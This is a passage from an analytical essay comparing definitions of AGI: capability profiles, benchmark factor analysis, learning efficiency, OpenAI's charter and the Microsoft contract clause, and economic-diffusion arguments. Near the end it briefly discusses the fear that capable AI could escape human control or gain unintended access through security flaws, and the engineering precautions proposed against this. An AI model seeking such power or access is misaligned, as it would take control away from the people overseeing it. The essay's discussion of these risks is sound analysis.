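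Much of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The pattern of errors is more informative. Rojas reports that mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Visual processing was one of GPT-5's weak domains in 2025, and it still seems to be weak in much newer models.

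### Average, minimum or profile

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 100 in nine of their ten domains and 0 in long-term memory storage. Its average of 90 sounds close to AGI, but they say the system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the score for each domain beside the total.

The more jobs need the missing ability, the worse the system would do at work. If each job needed six of the ten abilities, and every combination of six were equally common, the system would fail at six jobs in ten because they would need the missing one. The share of jobs that need long-term memory is probably higher. A contract drafter that forgot each client overnight could write a good contract from a complete brief, but it could not handle a month-long negotiation.

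One alternative is to use the lowest score instead of the average. Khoja and Hiscott lean toward this, writing that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link.

| System | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90 | 0 |
| 90 in every domain | 90 | 90 |
| 60 in every domain | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 57 | 0 |

The minimum separates the first two systems, which the average cannot do. But it also gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, although GPT-5 is far more capable. The minimum is misleading for people too. A blind lawyer's would be close to zero because of her score on visual processing, yet few people would say she lacks general intelligence. She has found other ways to do the work, just as engineers find ways around a model's weaknesses.

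The average also depends on how the designers divide up the list, a problem it shares with the Levels of AGI. If they merged knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one domain and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%. If they instead merged the two long-term memory domains, it would rise to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one reasonable choice among many.

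A profile avoids both problems because it doesn't combine the scores. An employer can check the abilities a job needs and ignore the rest. But a definition of AGI has to give a yes or a no, so it still needs a rule for interpreting the profile. An obvious rule, suggested by DeepMind's second invented system, is to require a score above the human median in all ten faculties. Few people would pass, even though the rule sounds like a description of an ordinary person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, one in eleven would be.

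A lower floor, at the tenth percentile, seems more reasonable. On the same assumptions, about six people in ten would be above it in every faculty, and a system with no long-term memory would still fail. But the blind lawyer would also fail, so a floor works better as a test for machines than as a definition of general intelligence.

### Do model scores share a general factor?

The one-in-eleven figure shows how much depends on whether abilities are correlated. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained this by a single underlying factor called *g*. Psychologists often look for it with principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, that component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

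*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. A single component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, far more than in people.

Part of this is an effect of time, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models released close together, and found 92% for those from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. He thinks the general factor weakened because laboratories stopped taking the same approach and began to specialise.

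The evidence for a strong general factor is good. The factor was statistically significant in every analysis large enough to test it, and Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models. The evidence for its decline is weaker, because each of those two periods contains only seven models. Krakauer also reports 64% for models after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models and a slightly different set of benchmarks. He acknowledges that he cannot statistically confirm a second factor. His data end in December 2025.

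Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation, with models improving at one thing at the expense of another. After subtracting the factor, he found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, with a mean correlation of −0.24 across all ten. But the subtraction would produce almost the same mean even if there were no trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so what remains after subtracting it has to sum to roughly zero, and five quantities with similar spreads that sum to zero have a mean correlation of −0.25. Some individual pairs may still reflect a real trade-off, such as school arithmetic and advanced science, which had a correlation of −0.80.

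A strong general factor means that one number captures most of the difference between models. This supports using an average score to rank models, but only on abilities like the ones tested. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, and an ability that every model lacks produces no differences. If all 19 models had scored zero on long-term memory, adding a memory test would not have changed the general factor. Models can therefore have a very strong general factor in Spearman's sense while lacking an ability that almost every person has.

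Tests designed for people may also not measure the same things in models. Psychologists have found that people who can repeat a long list of digits backwards tend to have good working memory for other purposes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) says that a factor records an association between scores, not a mechanism inside the system. It reports that ranking language models by human psychometric questionnaires did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks, and that for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Attitudes are quite different from working memory, so this is only indirect evidence against cognitive profiles, but it is a good reason to check a profile against performance on real tasks before relying on it.

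### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet's objection would remain even if every test were valid. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of} \left[ \text{weight} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

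The weight reflects how much each task matters. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system encountered in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The full version fixes the skill level the system must reach and averages over the courses of training that could lead to it. Chollet defines the quantities in terms of program lengths, so his measure, like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, cannot be computed exactly.

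Suppose an AI system that drafts contracts has trained on ten million of them, while a lawyer of equal skill has read two thousand. A cognitive profile would rate their drafting equally, because they would score the same on any test of it, but on Chollet's definition the system is much less intelligent. Its experience is 5,000 times greater, which increases the bottom of the fraction. Its generalisation difficulty is also small, because almost any new brief resembles a contract it has trained on, and this reduces the top.

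Chollet discounts this kind of skill because developers can supply it themselves. As Krakauer summarises the argument, enough training data will produce skill without implying any general capacity to reason. Developers could also produce it with hand-written rules or, in the extreme case, a table listing the answer to every question. The system's performance then shows how much the developers knew about the task in advance, and gives little indication of how the system will handle a task they did not foresee.

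The uneven profiles of recent models fit this account. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI progresses where training data and benchmarks are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. People leave behind enormous amounts of text but little record of how they noticed a mistake or changed their minds. The researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising three simple chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board, but most often filled it with invalid positions. One coding agent had imported a chess library that could have checked the positions but did not use it to do so. The researchers expect newer models to fix this error, but say it is hard to predict where the next one will be.

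The main reply to Chollet is that a slow learner can still become equally able. A client who wants a sound contract has no reason to care how many contracts an AI drafter read first. Burnell and colleagues take this view when they judge a system by what it accomplishes rather than how. An inefficient learner may even need less training in the long run than the people it replaces, because every new lawyer has to learn the law from the beginning, while developers can train a model once and copy it. If copies of the drafter do the work of more than 5,000 lawyers, the drafter will have read less per lawyer replaced than each lawyer did.

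This reply is convincing for tasks that stay the same and have plenty of examples, but it fails where the examples do not exist or the task keeps changing. Nobody can collect ten million negotiations of a kind that takes place once a decade, so a slow learner will never catch up with people at these. If a new statute makes a standard clause invalid, the lawyer can read it and adjust the next day. A drafter that needs thousands of revised contracts to adjust will get the clause wrong for months, and during that time it is less able than the lawyer.

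A defender of profiles can accept this and test learning as one ability among others. DeepMind's framework lists learning as one of ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points to storing new information and one point to working out a hidden rule from feedback. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that breadth in their definition means covering many domains, and doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. The remaining disagreement is over how much weight to give learning, which Chollet treats as the whole of intelligence and profiles treat as a small part. A small weight may be enough for someone choosing a system for a known job. Someone asking whether a system could take up any job a person could, including jobs that don't exist yet, should give learning far more weight.

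The two sides also have to agree on when learning starts. A test of learning normally begins when the system sees the new task, so it leaves out everything the system learned in training. Chollet's 2019 formula counts all relevant training, as either priors or experience. A defender of AI models can object that people also start with a great deal of innate knowledge, because evolution shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet does count that knowledge among the priors, but nobody knows how to measure it on the same scale as a training set. Practical tests therefore use simpler measures. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, and the ARC-AGI-3 games compare the number of moves it makes with the number human players make. GPT-6 Astra's use of few moves in those games is good evidence that it can adapt quickly to something unfamiliar,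 given what it already knows. It does not show that Astra is efficient by Chollet's formula, which also counts its training.

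## Economic definitions: able to do the work, or doing it

Under economic definitions of AGI, only a machine's work counts, not how efficiently it learned the skills to do it. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter is still on the company's website, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found no change to it since at least March 2019.

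### The charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much supervision is too much. An AI that drafts contracts without help, but needs a lawyer's approval before sending them, might or might not qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that replacing a worker requires some autonomy, but that the charter leaves readers to infer how much.

Because "systems" is plural, a thousand specialised programs, one for each occupation, might qualify together even though none of them is general. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", as quoted in TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That wording would exclude such a collection.

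"Outperform humans" excludes a tie, but it doesn't specify which people or what counts as better. A system that drafts slightly worse contracts than a typical lawyer, at a hundredth of the price, outperforms the lawyer on cost but not on quality. People who paraphrase the charter often change the threshold without noticing. Fortune (2025) describes a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which allows a tie and leaves out physical work. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes systems that outperform most humans, whereas in the charter "most" applies to the work.

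The meaning of "most" also depends on what is counted, such as jobs or wages. In a hypothetical economy, 60 workers earn $30,000 a year and 40 earn $120,000. An AI that outperforms only the 40 better-paid workers can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 73% of the wages. It can therefore do most of the work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs.

"Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, so the charter seems to require physical abilities that the capability frameworks exclude. The phrase leaves out raising one's own children, which nobody pays for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. An employer may replace a worker with a machine because the machine is cheap and easy to copy, even if it does nothing like the worker's thinking. A system could also match people at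 mental tasks that have no labour market.

The biggest ambiguity in the charter's definition is whether "outperform" refers to what AI could do or what it is already doing. "This car outruns a horse" can be true of a car that never leaves the garage, while "Index funds outperform most fund managers" is a claim about what has happened in real markets. On the first reading, AGI exists once AI could do most valuable work better than people, and on the second, only once AI is doing that work. The RAND review adopted the first reading, and Narayanan and Kapoor the second.

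### Three conditions for one occupation

AI can satisfy these readings years apart. Suppose that in 2027 an AI system can do the whole job of a commercial contract drafter as well as a typical drafter. A drafter costs an employer $150,000 a year. The system costs $600,000 a year for the same amount of work, including computing, integration with the firm's software and a specialist to monitor it. If that cost halves every year, it will equal the drafter's in 2029. Firms then have to test the system, retrain staff and renegotiate their insurance, and half of them are using it by 2034.

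The AI can do the job in 2027, but it costs more than the wage until 2029, and most employers don't use it until 2034. The charter does not mention cost, but other economic definitions do. For example, surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The conditions aren't always met in this order. Many companies replaced receptionists with recorded telephone menus that were much worse at the job, because the menus cost almost nothing. Widespread use therefore doesn't prove that a machine can do the work as well as the people it replaced.

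Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models the same three conditions for a whole economy. AI capability, $A$, grows by about 8% per unit of time. As it grows, the share of tasks that AI can do, $q$, rises towards 100%, and the cost of replacing a unit of human labour, $m$, falls towards zero. In Song's numerical example, with the wage set at 1:

$$A = 0.35\,e^{0.08t}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-0.55A}, \qquad m = 5\,e^{-0.38A}$$

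Employers move towards using AI for everything it can do, at a speed that depends on how much it costs compared with people. They hardly move while AI is much more expensive, move at half speed when the costs are equal, and approach full speed as AI becomes much cheaper. At full speed, they close the gap between what AI can do and what they use it for at a rate of 28% per unit of time.

Song does not state the unit of time. The table below assumes that it is a year and that the model starts in January 2026. Song reports the times for equal cost and the two 99% milestones, and the times for the two halfway milestones follow from the equations.

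| Milestone | Time in the model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of all tasks | 16.0 | 2042 |
| AI costs the same as the wage | 31.2 | 2057 |
| AI does half of all tasks | 33.9 | 2059 |
| AI can do 99% of tasks | 39.7 | 2065 |
| AI does 99% of tasks | 49.0 | 2074 |

Song chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so these dates are not a forecast. If "most" means more than half, AGI arrives in 2042 under a definition based on ability and 17 years later, in 2059, under one based on use. In 2057, when the costs become equal, AI can do 90% of tasks but is doing 16% of them.

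The cause of the delay also depends on the threshold. At the 50% threshold, the delay is nearly all due to cost, since AI is about three times as expensive as people in 2042 and employers take less than three years to adopt it once it costs the same. By the time AI can do 99% of tasks, it costs about a fifth of the wage, and the remaining nine years are due to slow adoption.

The model cannot tell us whether adoption will really be slow, because Song assumed its speed. It also gives every task the same cost, and never lets employers use AI for a task it cannot do, which rules out the telephone menus. (Song goes on to derive a falling rate of profit from the Marxian premise that only human labour creates new value. The dates do not depend on this.)

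### Definitions by impact

Some definitions are based only on how much AI changes the world, without comparing it to workers. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He did not require generality, so a system that could only do scientific research, but did it extremely well, could qualify.

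The Future Fund, a foundation that ran a prize competition on AI forecasts in 2022, defined AGI partly by its impact. Its definition covered a world in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, as well as AI systems that "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". Human extinction qualified automatically, even though it would not show up as economic growth.

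One reader asked whether this meant that AGI would exist if somebody used a narrow AI tool to create a virus that wiped out humanity. The fund said no, though it would probably count the case if the AI had formed the intention itself and had made and released the virus without human direction. A pure impact definition can't distinguish between these cases, because their effect on the world is the same, so the fund's answer relies on the system's autonomy.

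Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, prefers to judge AGI by a public statistic, the growth rate of the world economy. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called a company announcing its own AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was 10% growth. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add about $10 trillion of output in the first year. At that rate, the economy would double in a little over seven years.

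Nadella reasoned that people who compare AI to the industrial revolution should expect growth to match. He also mentioned lower figures, including 5% after inflation for developed countries. But annual growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3%, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone*, and it changed the world because that growth continued for decades. The industrial revolution would fail Nadella's test, and an AI could be transformative by Karnofsky's definition without bringing annual growth close to 10%.

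A country rebuilding after a war can grow at 10% without AI, so anyone who adopts Nadella's criterion also has to show that AI caused the growth. That is much harder than looking up the growth rate.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

For several years, very large payments depended on a definition of AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so the contract had to define it. The contract uses the charter's definition, changed to the singular. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

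Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under a further agreement from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as additional to the requirement that AGI outperform people at work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

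The profit threshold repeats the charter's ambiguity. A system able to generate $100 billion may not have earned anything yet, so the companies could have disagreed about whether to use forecast or actual profits. The $100 billion figure also seems to have more to do with repaying investors than with intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investments of about $13 billion.

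Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft was said to be worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI had a financial reason to do so, because according to Reuters it was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and reaching AGI would essentially end those payments.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Some of Microsoft's rights also became less dependent on AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. But its exclusive rights would still end at AGI, and the revenue payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI before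 then.

With the panel in place, OpenAI no longer had the final word, but the announcement included no test for the experts to apply. They would presumably have to decide for themselves what "most" meant. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, subject to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is more cautious, noting that the companies did not explain their reasons or say whether the panel still had a role.

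At the September press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He could therefore welcome people to "the AGI era" without affecting what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

A contract trigger should be something both sides can observe and neither controls. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors agree to cover an insurer's losses from a rare disaster. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers like the wind speed at a named location. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, part of the price often depends on whether the US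 regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

The charter's definition was a poor trigger because the companies could disagree about whether a system met it, and OpenAI's power to decide alone made this worse. Actual profits are easier to check, but OpenAI could have delayed them by spending more, and they are a poor measure of what its systems can do. The 2026 agreement replaced the trigger with a date and a cap, which leave the companies much less to dispute.

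This is a good reason not to make payments depend on AGI, but it does not show that the definition is useless for other purposes. Economists find it useful to talk about recoveries, even though "when the economy recovers" would be a poor due date for a payment. The problem may persist in other contracts. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's recent investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

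### Is it a category error to test for AGI?

A better-drafted clause would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who call laboratory tests of the charter's definition a category error. They argue that whether AI can do a whole job depends partly on what society permits, as in the case of the medical researcher.

This objection relies on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is a system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is its ability to change the surrounding world, which depends on what people allow. Those who raise the objection find both in the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant.

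They also think that even if we only want to know whether AI could do a job, we will not find out until it is in use everywhere, because nobody can simulate real work realistically enough.

The main reply is that feasibility can be estimated without waiting for adoption. Some forecasters define their threshold as AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use it. For the medical researcher, testers could ask the AI and human researchers to design trials, and have experts judge the designs without knowing who wrote them. The testers could also give the AI and the researchers data from a finished trial and compare their analyses. Finally, they could let the AI run a low-risk study, perhaps of reminders to take medicine, with a doctor able to stop the study at any time.

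The charge of a category error fails if the charter requires only that AI be able to do the work. An engineer can establish that a bridge would carry a 40-tonne lorry even if the law forbids lorries of that weight to cross it. Likewise, "would outperform a medical researcher if we allowed it" is a claim about the system. The objection succeeds only if the charter requires AI to actually be doing the work, because that is a fact about the world that no laboratory test can establish.

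The point about evidence is harder to answer. Nobody has a theory connecting test results to success in a job that is as well tested as engineers' theory of how bridges carry weight. Errors in the tests may also not cancel out across occupations. If every test leaves out vague instructions and uncooperative colleagues, the results will overstate the AI's ability in nearly every job.

This matters most when the result is close to the threshold. If tests suggest that AI can do 60% of valuable work, but the true figure could be 20 percentage points lower, the tests cannot show whether AI can do most of it. If they suggest 95%, the same error still leaves a clear majority. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a laboratory cannot identify the moment when AI crosses the threshold, but it may be able to show that AI is well past it.

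### Hard cases

The table below applies five criteria to three imaginary cases. The first is a general system that can do nearly every job but is banned everywhere. In the second, a general system has taken over most of the work people used to do, and that work has become very cheap. The third is a narrow product that earns its developer a fortune.

| Criterion | Banned system | Automated work becomes cheap | Profitable narrow product |
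|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do most valuable work | Yes | Depends on the date of the job list | No |
| Doing most valuable work | No | Depends on the prices used | No |
| Transformative AI | No | Probably | Only if its effects are vast |
| World growth of 10% | No | Possibly | Very unlikely |
| $100 billion in profit | No | Possibly | Yes |

A labour ministry can reasonably decide not to count the banned system, because nobody has lost a job to it, but a security agency should count it, because someone could steal it and run it illegally. A ban also makes feasibility harder to judge, since it prevents the supervised trials that would provide the best evidence.

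The second case is a problem for the phrase "economically valuable". Suppose people do $100 billion of work a year, and AI takes over tasks worth $60 billion at a tenth of the price. Those tasks are now worth $6 billion. If the displaced workers find new work worth $50 billion, the total is $96 billion. AI's share of the work by value has fallen from 60% to about 6%, even though it still does all the same tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe humans as "a moving target" because people move to whatever AI has not yet automated.

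The value of automated work does not have to fall. If contracts drop to a tenth of their price and clients buy twenty times as many, total spending doubles. Nadella expects cheaper AI to increase demand, and he told Patel that this happened with cloud computing in India, where the market grew far larger than the server market had ever been. Whether AI does "most economically valuable work" may then depend on how much more people buy when prices fall, which is a strange basis for a definition of intelligence.

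Fixing the list of jobs in advance avoids this. A system that can do 90% of the roles of 2025 keeps that ability whatever happens to prices afterwards. But a fixed list becomes less informative as it ages. In 1800 most people worked in farming, and tractors and combine harvesters now do much of that work better than people can, but they aren't general intelligences. A list from 2025 could similarly become too easy if AI developers trained systems for each job on it and people had moved on to other work.

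The work test mattered in the reported Microsoft agreement because a profit threshold alone could count a narrow product as AGI. An AI that only designed weight-loss drugs, for example, could earn $100 billion. A profit threshold could also miss a general system. If several companies sold equally good general systems, competition could push prices close to cost, and nearly all the benefit would go to customers. Nadella expects something similar, with the biggest winners being the industries that use AI rather than the technology companies. AI could then do most of the world's work without any developer reaching $100 billion in profit, because profit measures only the part of the gain that the seller keeps.

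## The argument that diffusion matters more than any threshold

Every definition so far sets a threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that crossing it would change little at first. Their category-error objection to OpenAI's charter is part of a broader argument, which they set out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and applied to AGI a month later in *AGI is not a milestone*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world, but over decades. They think a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not affect what businesses, governments or safety researchers do.

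### The steps of the argument

1. AI affects the economy only when people put it to use.
2. Widespread use requires products, trained staff, reorganised firms, and new laws and norms.
3. People and institutions make these changes slowly, however fast the models improve.
4. So no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects.
5. AGI is important because of its effects, which depend on what people build around a system after its release. So people can recognise AGI only in retrospect.

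The first step is close to a truism. (Building data centres can raise output before anyone uses the models, but investors pay for them in the hope of later use.)

The second step depends on the difference between a model and a product. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of the sequence: language models are the invention, AI code editors are a product, individuals making simple apps are early adopters, and software tailored to each person might come last. A good exam result belongs to the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall of legal knowledge and leaves out practical legal skills that are harder to test. Even a model with those skills would need surrounding software. Social media recommendation systems run on general machine-learning models, but the code around those models can run to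 about a million lines. An AI contract drafter would similarly have to work with a firm's document system, confidentiality rules and billing.

Progress in the third step is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that tests can mislead. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

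Learning from experience is also slower outside a computer. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but it took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand driving at each stage. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

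The fifth step works only for definitions based on impact, since testers can apply a capability definition before a system's release. Narayanan and Kapoor have also become less sure that hindsight will help. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that people may not know even afterwards whether someone has built AGI, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

### The contrast with the atomic bomb

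People who treat AGI as a milestone often compare it to the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison fails in two ways. First, the bomb's explosion left no doubt that it worked, but when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI and others saw marginal improvements. Second, the bomb had immediate effects, which they do not expect of AGI. It contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then to a new world order. They conclude that a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be misguided, since its managers could not tell when they had succeeded or how much more to invest.

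However, the atomic bomb had immediate effects because a single air force could use it without anyone else adopting it. Some uses of AI could also have immediate effects without wide adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think needs a separate analysis, so their contrast between AI and the bomb is weakest for AI weapons.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor use their distinction between capability and power to answer the fear that AI above some level of capability will escape human control. Many people with this fear doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but want to stop it from turning into power. For example, an AI that drafts contracts better than any lawyer could still have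 no authority to sign them. They recommend ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle whether people will withhold power from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses have good reasons to. Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. But people notice car crashes and know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media's harms were much harder to attribute to a product, so companies had less reason to be careful. If the harm from AI is similarly hard to trace, competition may push firms to give AI too much power.

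A capable system might also gain access that nobody meant to give it, for example by exploiting a security flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on stronger cybersecurity to prevent this. The strength needed depends on the system's capability, so capability and access can't be kept entirely separate.

### Electricity and later precedents

The main historical evidence comes from the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity, which *AI as Normal Technology* summarises. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years the benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine typically drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came from redesigning the whole factory around production lines. That required different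 buildings, new ways of controlling the work, and workers with more autonomy, whom factories had to hire and train differently. Industries could discover what worked only by experimenting.

Counting users gives much shorter times. About 20% of American adults had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market model, while 40% had adopted generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product. By this count, AI gained users about three times as fast per year. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that most people used AI only occasionally. In August 2024 it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of US work hours, with an estimated gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. (Both ends of that range imply that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.)

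"AI as Normal Technology" suggests that AI adoption may have been slower than personal computer adoption once hours of use are counted. This is possible, but the paper gives no figure for the hours people spent on early personal computers, so the comparison remains open.

Electricity may be a poor guide to AI in other ways. Factories needed wiring and new buildings, and their owners had a reason to keep old equipment until it wore out. Most offices already have the computers they need to use AI. New firms can also avoid reorganising. A law firm founded in 2028 could plan its work around AI from the start and take clients from older firms, although it would still need licensed lawyers and clients who trusted it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly cite electricity, computers and the internet, and so few precedents make a delay of decades plausible but don't establish it as a rule.

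Software engineering is a more recent test, because coding agents are very capable, firms adopted them quickly and few regulations stand in the way. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that there is now enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain capability. New York requires companies that file notices of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had reported that it was, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off, or about 0.2%.

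They explain this by dividing the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and answer for. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that coding was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, each engineer could finish 50% more projects, far short of ten times as many.

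This is good evidence against sudden layoffs, though the companies are reporting on themselves. It is weaker evidence against gradual job losses, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI affects employment mainly through reduced hiring. The 50% limit also holds only while AI can't speed up deciding and delivering. They think better models alone will not overcome this, which is a prediction about capability.

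### AI as added labour

Adopting an AI that could do nearly everything an employee does might be more like hiring someone than like installing electric motors. A law firm does not redesign its office when it hires a junior lawyer, because the lawyer learns the house style, asks colleagues about unwritten rules and gets used to the firm's software. If an AI could do the same, the firm could train it once and then run a hundred copies, without much of the kind of reorganisation that delayed the benefits of electricity.

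Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers. Factory owners were disappointed when they used the electric motor as a drop-in replacement for the steam engine. But this precedent doesn't answer the objection that an adaptable AI, unlike a motor, could ask people how a workplace operates. Narayanan and Kapoor's better reply is that no laboratory can build such an AI without a great deal of real-world feedback, which takes time to collect.

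They set out this position in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with the researcher Nicholas Carlini and three *AI 2027* authors. In that scenario, AI progress accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research. The joint piece uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply.

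Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. Workers could probably switch to other tasks when AI took over theirs, and industries would hand work over to AI gradually as they came to trust it. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all, because the AI would be better than displaced workers at switching to new tasks.

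The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The team's median forecasts were then 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their forecasts when they published *AI 2027*.

This agreement means the argument depends more on capability than it first appears to. *AI as Normal Technology* presents economic impact as slow no matter how fast AI methods improve, and the later guide says a breakthrough tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of the theory. But strong AGI would remove several of the main obstacles to adoption, including having to retrain staff and write down what they know.

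Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the joint piece says "developed and deployed", and that law and public distrust could still delay deployment. This is a reasonable reply, but those obstacles vary greatly between industries and would slow deployment much more in medicine than in advertising.

### Automated AI research

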